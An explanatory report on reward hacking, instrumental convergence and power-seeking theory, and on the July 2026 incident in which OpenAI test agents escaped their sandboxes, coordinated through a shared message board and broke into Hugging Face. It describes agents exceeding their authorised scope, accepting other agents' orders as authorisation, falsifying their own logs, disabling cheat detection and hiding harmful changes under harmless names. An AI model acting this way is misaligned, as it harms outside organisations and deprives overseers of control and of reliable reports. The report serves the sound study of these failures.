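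Some researchers are trying to predict when reward-seeking will appear. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. For example, a model that makes 1,000 training attempts spread over ten tasks, each with its own trick, can practise each trick 100 times. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 tasks, it can practise each trick only once, but it can practise working out what the grader wants in every attempt.

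*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, similarly proposes that enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even when it starts out very improbable. If this holds for real models, it's awkward for developers, because they usually correct a model that has learned a narrow trick by adding more varied tasks.

### Whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour

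Anthropic tested whether learning to game programming exercises could lead a model to do something much more serious, such as attack a company. It trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating was possible, then placed the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face incident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk.

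The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside organisations. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its released models, and none behaved as badly.

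This is the clearest evidence that rewarded cheating can cause the wider behaviour, because the model can be compared with an earlier version of itself. However, its training concentrated on exploitable tasks, while ordinary training contains some of these among many sound ones. Anthropic also doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or of the real incidents in 2026.

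A milder example came from ordinary training in February 2026, when Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model had also found that it could score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't yet learned to do this.

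### Notes between attempts and systems that rewrite themselves

Training changes agents slowly and developers control it, but agents can influence each other faster by leaving notes. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it in storage that many agents shared. Other agents found notes like this one, concluded that they weren't alone and began to reply, although OpenAI had not given them a tool for talking to each other.

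OpenAI thinks the habit came from training on tasks where it did provide such a tool and where cooperating helped. When it looked back over one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, had risen sharply. Through notes, one agent's lucky discovery can become the starting point for all the others within hours, and this played a part in the July break-in.

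Some systems go further and rewrite their own code. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented in May 2025. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests changes and keeps the useful ones, as evolution does.

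The system starts as a programming agent built around an existing language model. In each round, it picks an agent from its collection and has that agent propose a change to its own code. The system then tests the changed agent on programming tasks and adds it to the collection if it works. After 80 rounds, the system's success rate on a set of real software repairs had risen from 20 to 50 percent. All the changes were to the tools and procedures around the language model, which stayed the same.

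The system hacked its reward too. Some agents had falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers set up a score that penalised such claims. One agent got a perfect score by disabling the detection, despite instructions not to, and kept making things up. The researchers, who had run everything in a sandbox, noticed because they kept a full record of every change.

No system has yet trained its own successor without people, but AI companies are working towards it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. If a model helps write the tasks and graders for its successor, a flaw it has learned to exploit could end up in the successor's training. This is still a worry about the future, and the evidence for it comes from small-scale results like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

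### How often current models cheat

How often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tests for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests launched in December 2026. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

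*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Its broad definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

All the major developers use reinforcement learning, so a gap between cheating rates of 0.8 and 62.8 percent suggests that it doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking tests, which are harder and reward persistence in getting past obstacles. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks each and checked every record individually. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those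 passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only about 26 percent. All but one of the models cheated. Cheating became much less common when Kouremetis forbade it in increasingly strict terms, but the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test's infrastructure.

AISI got a similar result in July, when all five leading models it tested cheated on hacking tasks and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

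### When an unexpected route is what people want

People often want a problem-solver to find unplanned routes. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was one, and companies pay security testers to find ways in that nobody foresaw. OpenAI writes in its report that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be the desired behaviour, so the boundary between wanted and unwanted ones is difficult to draw during training. A developer who penalised every surprise would produce a system that could only repeat known solutions.

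So surprise is a poor sign that something has gone wrong. A better test is whether the person who set the task would still accept the result after seeing how the agent got it. OpenAI was delighted with the box-riding seekers, but it would not have accepted the copied library, because the agent was supposed to write one itself.

The problem with the altered-time post is harder to detect. The user asked for a post showing a certain time and got one. Only the method was unacceptable, because an agent shouldn't take over the machine to publish a post. The racing boat's failure would be obvious to anyone who checked whether it had finished the race, but OpenAI would have found nothing wrong with the post, however carefully it checked.

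## Why access, resources and persistence help with almost any goal

An OpenAI agent took control of a whole machine to put a particular time on one social media post. That control was an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The same control would have been just as useful for copying a file or passing a test. Some researchers argue that a few instrumental goals help with so many tasks that a capable AI will tend to pursue them whatever its job is. If they are right, we can't predict much about what a system will do along the way just from knowing that it has only one job.

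### From a chess robot to a general argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), a post on his website, reasons that if more resources help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. You should also improve your algorithms, and make copies of yourself if that means more chess. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a chess-playing robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

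None of this requires the robot to be hostile or ambitious. But copies need to run on computers, most of which belong to other people.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put the argument in general form and named it "instrumental convergence". He claimed that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the argument to suggest, with many hedges, that building a machine far more intelligent than people would by default lead to catastrophe for humanity.

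For an agent that breaks into computers, the argument has three premises. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that more access, more resources and not being stopped make success more likely for many goals. An agent looking for a file does better with more accounts to log in with, more computing time and a connection that nobody cuts off. The work has to persist, but no particular copy of the agent does, and a note left for the next agent can be enough to continue the work. Bostrom points out that software can easily duplicate itself, so it may have little reason to protect any single copy.

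The second premise is that a capable agent will notice these advantages. Bostrom expects this to become more likely as agents become more intelligent. Current agents already notice them in simple cases, as o1 did when it used its unexpected control over a test's machines to get the flag.

The third premise is that an agent will pursue these advantages once it notices them, unless something prevents it. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He wrote that people file their tax returns because it saves them trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, since something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort or risk of getting it.

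### A theorem about most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example illustrates the main idea. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one switches it off, which is one end state. The right one opens a room from which it can reach any of three other end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and its goal assigns a numerical reward to each of the four.

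If we don't know the list, we can treat the four rewards as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. An agent that always makes the best choice will press the left button only if the highest reward is there, so it presses the right button three times in four. If the room led to k end states, the chance of pressing the right button would be k/(k + 1), or 99 percent for 99 end states.

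Turner and colleagues' proof rearranges rewards instead of drawing them at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The 10 lands on the switched-off state in six of them and on one of the other three states in 18, so the agent presses the right button in three quarters of the orders. The theorem is about "most" goals in the sense that, whatever goal we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

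The paper defines the power of a position s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't change. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

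Shutdown is the most important application, because a switched-off agent usually has no further options. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. If the rules stay the same but the rewards vary, most goals favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

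The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent is optimal, so it always finds the best course of action for its goal.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The options that one choice opens up must include a copy of the options that the other opens up, as the three end states in the room include a copy of the single one.
- The main result about shutdown is for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so a delay costs them nothing.
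- All rearrangements of a goal count equally, although designers try to produce some goals and avoid others.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but write that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

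Even in the model, power isn't always worth seeking. In one example, the move that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

### What most goals can tell us about one agent

An agent acts only on the goal it actually has. If the agent with two buttons gets a reward of 10 for being switched off, it will press the left button, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its rewards would have made it press the right one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks this is a serious problem for the theorem. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding more crimes to the list, such as blackmailing or murdering her, increases the share of rearranged values that favour some crime. But it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because his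 values came from his upbringing and weren't picked at random.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the practice of counting end states. It replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. With the two buttons, replacing the one end state on the left with four would make the left button the best choice four times in seven. Thorstad thinks there are two ways to respond. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would see that all those states amount to much the same thing, then counting end states is a poor guide to what it would do. The second response is more plausible, because an agent shouldn't find four ways of counting sheep four times as attractive as one.

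An agent also won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The philosopher Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

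Gallow also tests the thesis with decision theory, using an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or longer sequences of choices, he finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires or allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

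The bias towards more choices is close to Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing can lead to more choices, the bias favours playing. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

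Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that extreme resources help with almost any goal compared with having nothing, but often don't help at all compared with moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. An agent will rarely have to choose between extreme resources and nothing, and Sharadin notes that we could keep agents out of that dangerous choice by guaranteeing them a basic income. The equivalent for a hacking agent would be a task that it can complete by a permitted route.

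These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence about any particular agent. But the critics are mostly arguing against the claim that AI will disempower or destroy humanity, which requires an agent to seek enormous power regardless of the consequences. A harmful break-in requires much less. An agent that takes over one hospital computer to get a file can harm the hospital without seeking extreme resources in Sharadin's sense.

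Thorstad is also optimistic that language models understand morality well enough to avoid gross misreadings of their goals. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer is good evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of how an agent will act during a long task, as the gap between judgment and action in SEAM suggests.

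The idea that access helps with most goals may matter more for training than for the theorem. If wider access helps with many of a model's training tasks and graders check only results, training will repeatedly reward seeking access, whatever the goal of each task. This doesn't require the model to be optimal or to have a randomly chosen goal. This is an inference, but it fits Apollo Research's prediction that varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Training could also teach the opposite habit if graders consistently penalised access that a task didn't permit.

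### A break-in needs no theorem

For a hacking agent, the first premise hardly needs an argument. If the file is on a machine the agent can't yet open, the agent has to gain access to that machine to succeed. Access is part of the task, so the agent would seek it even if it were useless for every other goal. Thorstad's point about particular goals helps here, since we know this agent's goal and that access serves it.

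It remains uncertain how much access the agent will seek, and to whose systems. Suppose its goal involves only one file on one machine, but it needs a password, and each machine it breaks into has a 10 percent chance of containing a copy. The agent breaks into machines one at a time and stops as soon as it finds the password, so it never takes more access than it needs. On average, it will still break into ten machines, and there is a 12 percent chance that it will break into more than 20.

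Now suppose that the agent is permitted to search only two of those machines. It has a 19 percent chance of finding the password if it stops there, but it will almost certainly find it eventually if it carries on through everyone else's machines. The incentive to go further comes entirely from the task, so we don't need to assume that the agent values power or has any plans beyond retrieving the file.

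Resources and persistence are less essential than access, but they help for similar reasons. More computing time lets the agent try more routes. A second way into a system is useful if someone closes the first. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of success when it keeps running and none when someone stops it, avoiding the stop raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points. Whether it acts on this incentive depends on what else it values, what its training rewarded and whether it has a way to avoid being stopped. Some agents in the 2026 incidents did seek money, accounts or wider access, so these incentives aren't only theoretical.

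Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, don't help with every task. In Gallow's example, an agent called Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing technology or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Similarly, an agent that can already open the file it wants has no use for ten more machines. An agent has the most reason to pursue instrumental goals when the direct route is slow or blocked, as it usually is in a break-in because the target's owners have tried to block it.

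### Whether the danger ends when the goal is complete

A natural objection is that an agent with a one-off task has no further use for access or resources once it has its file, unlike a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom answers this in a footnote with the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and correct any mistakes. It could then check again. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but if checking had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would never stop.

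An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99 percent sure it has succeeded. A round of checking and repair that raises the chance to 99.9 percent is worth 0.009. The next round, to 99.99 percent, is worth 0.0009. All the rounds together can never add more than 0.01, but each is worth slightly more than nothing. If each round also takes effort that the agent counts as a loss of 0.001, it will do the first round and skip the second. Making that loss a hundred times smaller adds only two more rounds. So Bostrom's argument works for an agent that loses nothing by checking, but even a tiny loss per round soon stops the checking.

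However, the cost has to matter to the agent. If a company pays for the computing time and the agent's score doesn't take it into account, the agent's goal gives it no reason to use less. In practice, companies limit how many steps an agent can take or how much it can spend, and these limits end the run whether or not the agent is certain.

Bostrom's example of an AI that checks its work endlessly is also a poor description of today's hacking agents. They are language models that act on habits learned in training rather than calculating the expected value of every possible action. They usually stop when the model gives its final answer. In a capture-the-flag test, the grader can often confirm at once that the flag is correct, so the agent has nothing left to check.

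The argument fits better when a goal has no natural end. Obama's first example, an algorithm that maximises profits on the stock exchange, has such a goal because more money always counts as doing better. Another example is a narrow but ongoing task, such as keeping a website online. An agent never finishes that job, and switching the agent off could directly cause it to fail.

An AI whose goal has a clear end point can still cause harm before it gets there. Turner and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to prove a single theorem, the Riemann hypothesis. The machine could stop as soon as it had a proof, but the harm happens before then. Completing the task doesn't reverse the damage either. An agent that has retrieved its file gains nothing by closing the accounts it opened along the way, because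 its goal doesn't include cleaning up.

If the task is impossible, an agent with a bounded goal can never achieve it. Until the agent gives up or reaches its step limit, more access always looks as if it might help, so its incentives are much like those of an agent with an unbounded goal.

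## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to, so the case can test Obama's first claim, that an algorithm with a single job could itself be dangerous.

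### What the test asked for

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that university researchers designed with advice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system and part of a web browser. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Often that input only crashes the program. The agent has to turn it into a working attack that gives it control it shouldn't have, and prove it by retrieving a flag.

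Under Wang and colleagues' rules, an agent must get the flag by using the flaw described in its instructions. A second AI reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent didn't use an easier way in. OpenAI left this check out of its version of the test, but the agents didn't know that.

The test is hard. In the results published in May, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the tasks when given two hours for each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

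In July, OpenAI gave the test to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and to an internal research model it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use. In its later experiments, those safeguards made attacks on outside systems far rarer.

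### Warning signs in May and June

The trouble had started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet but had no internet access. The agent tried to get online, failed, and happened to leave a file in storage that other agents shared. Four days later, another agent left the note asking for a missing file, and others began to reply.

By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. They found publicly exposed credentials for six Hugging Face users and used them to create a store of files on the company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, although the July agents also began with exposed credentials. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting online around the same time.

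On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared storage service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the alarm to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

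The repair closed the openings the agents had used, but many of the tasks were still impossible and the agents were just as persistent. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

### Out of the sandbox

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. Much of what is known about their reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

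The main message board began with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. After hours of work, it had concluded that the flaw in its instructions couldn't lead to the flag. It had also noticed signs of other agents in the shared storage, so on the evening of 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

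On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. They didn't find the solutions they were looking for there, but the application gave them a more convenient connection to the internet and a base for later attacks. The takeover didn't reach Modal's own platform. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.

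### The break-in of 11 to 13 July

Early on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return confidential data, including some of the company's credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters, which are groups of linked servers. As in an ordinary break-in, the agents used credentials from each machine to get into the next, but hundreds of them were working at once and sharing whatever they found.

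By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They gathered credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and private network. They also took private data, including a large file of material for CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, from a user's account. They copied some private data into public datasets. One agent changed a private collection of source code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never became part of a working product.

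The known harm was the theft of private code and data, the exposure of credentials and the cleanup work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI later found that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at other services.

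The agents could have done much more damage. One had a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's working machines. It decided that doing so would be a serious ethical risk and left the machines alone, but it kept using its stolen credentials.

The attack began to weaken before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

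### How the two companies found out

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from beginning to end, but the company did not know whose system it was. It had used its own AI tools to detect and analyse the attack, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

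OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face still hadn't publicly attributed the attack to anyone.

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to the answer. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Agents there went on to gain administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and hadn't taken part in the earlier events, but they had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

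OpenAI began shutting down the test that day. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier and had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part and called the incident "unprecedented".

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the report as an account of "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

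### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board, perhaps because they never found it. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

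These counts are fairly reliable. When METR picked 100 messages at random, it found the agents that wrote 99 of them in its records. Its conclusions about what the agents were thinking are less certain, because three people had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 agents' records, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

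The AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. One described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. METR didn't catch the analysts lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or what the agents did after 13 July. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company for the analysis.

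### Why separate agents worked together

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The shared storage let them communicate, but it doesn't explain why an agent with its own task would spend hours helping with another agent's.

One reason is that the agents shared a problem. A solution to one task would help only the few agents assigned to it, while a way to fool the scorer would help every agent that was stuck. An agent also couldn't do some of the work alone, because it normally stops running when it submits its answer and so never sees how the scoring works. Through the message board, other agents could learn something from its submission and use it later.

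Many of them also gave up little by helping. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others believed they had ruined their chances by seeing their flag too early, which they called being "poisoned". One poisoned agent had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR describes much of this behaviour as altruistic, as did some of the agents, but this agent thought it had little to lose.

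The research model's habit of cooperating, picked up in training, probably contributed too. Agents also treated requests on the board much like instructions from a user. On 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget took over its notes and became a kind of manager. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

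The agents developed personal mailboxes and rules for putting work on hold. They eventually added digital signatures, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But they still coordinated poorly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an agent complaining on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work.

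A limit on what one agent can do in a single run may therefore be a poor guide to what a group can do. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also points out that by 13 July the agents had not achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer, so some of this coordination may have been wasted.

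### Impossible tasks and long runs

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22 percent. But 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of this difference would appear even if impossible tasks didn't make agents more willing to cheat. Agents that solve their task stop, so those that can't solve it have more time to find the board and ask for help. But the agents' chains of thought suggest that impossible tasks also made them more willing to cheat, since many concluded that their task was impossible and then started looking for another way to pass.

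A task that nobody has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could get credit for a task that can't be solved as intended by finding the flag some other way.

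OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer. It had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. Longer runs matter partly because they give an agent more chances to find the board. An agent with a 2 percent chance of finding it in any given hour would have an 18 percent chance within ten hours and a 77 percent chance within three days, even if its behaviour never changed. But OpenAI thinks the agents' behaviour did change, and that they turned to more clearly forbidden methods the longer they were stuck.

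This makes it hard to judge an agent from short tests, because an agent that stays within its scope for two hours on a solvable task may go outside it on the third day of an impossible one.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's first explanation, in its July admission, was that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

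METR found the agents hardly needed the answer sheet. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent had suggested a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read about the test's second check in Wang and colleagues' paper. They believed an AI would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They hoped Hugging Face would have records of earlier attempts, and some thought part of the scoring system might be there.

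Because OpenAI hadn't included the second check, the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

METR had its AI analysts classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could give more than one reason.

| What the agent wanted or was doing | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
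| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The two main categories overlap, because the record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

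By August, OpenAI's and METR's accounts had moved closer together. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary cause of the incident, but it adds that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking because of the check they imagined, "for no improvement on evaluation score." METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept attacking for days.

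If METR is right, the agents pursued a slightly different goal from the one in their instructions. The instructions set a very narrow goal, to obtain one flag through one flaw, and warned that any other method would fail. The agents treated the warning as a fact about the scorer that they had to get around. The threat of failing didn't deter them, because an agent with an impossible task would fail anyway if it obeyed.

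The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials also show instrumental goals in practice. Many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them pass, but expected it to be useful to somebody. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

METR also found that at least 96 agents, about 7 percent of those it studied, had put false entries in the records of their own actions. All the examples it found were small tests, but it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR received a different set of logs.

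METR, like OpenAI, found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents deceived outsiders most clearly at Hugging Face, where they gave harmful changes harmless-sounding names, such as "CI diagnostics", which suggests a routine software check.

### Agents that knew it was out of scope

The agents understood what their task permitted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples it checked, METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

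In some cases, agents seem to have accepted a message from another agent in place of the user's permission. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, because its instructions didn't cover real harm to an outside company. Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

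A few agents refused to take part. One looked at the board, saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also mentions agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Other agents had strangely selective scruples. One considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It would have had to use an email account it had found in the application it had broken into, so it first asked the board for consent. Another agent, 38148C, had found the Hugging Face credentials the attack started from, but it vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed.

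These refusals show that the research model had some understanding of limits and sometimes acted on it, but they made little difference to the attack. Hundreds of agents were sharing what they found, so when one refused, the others kept the access they already had.

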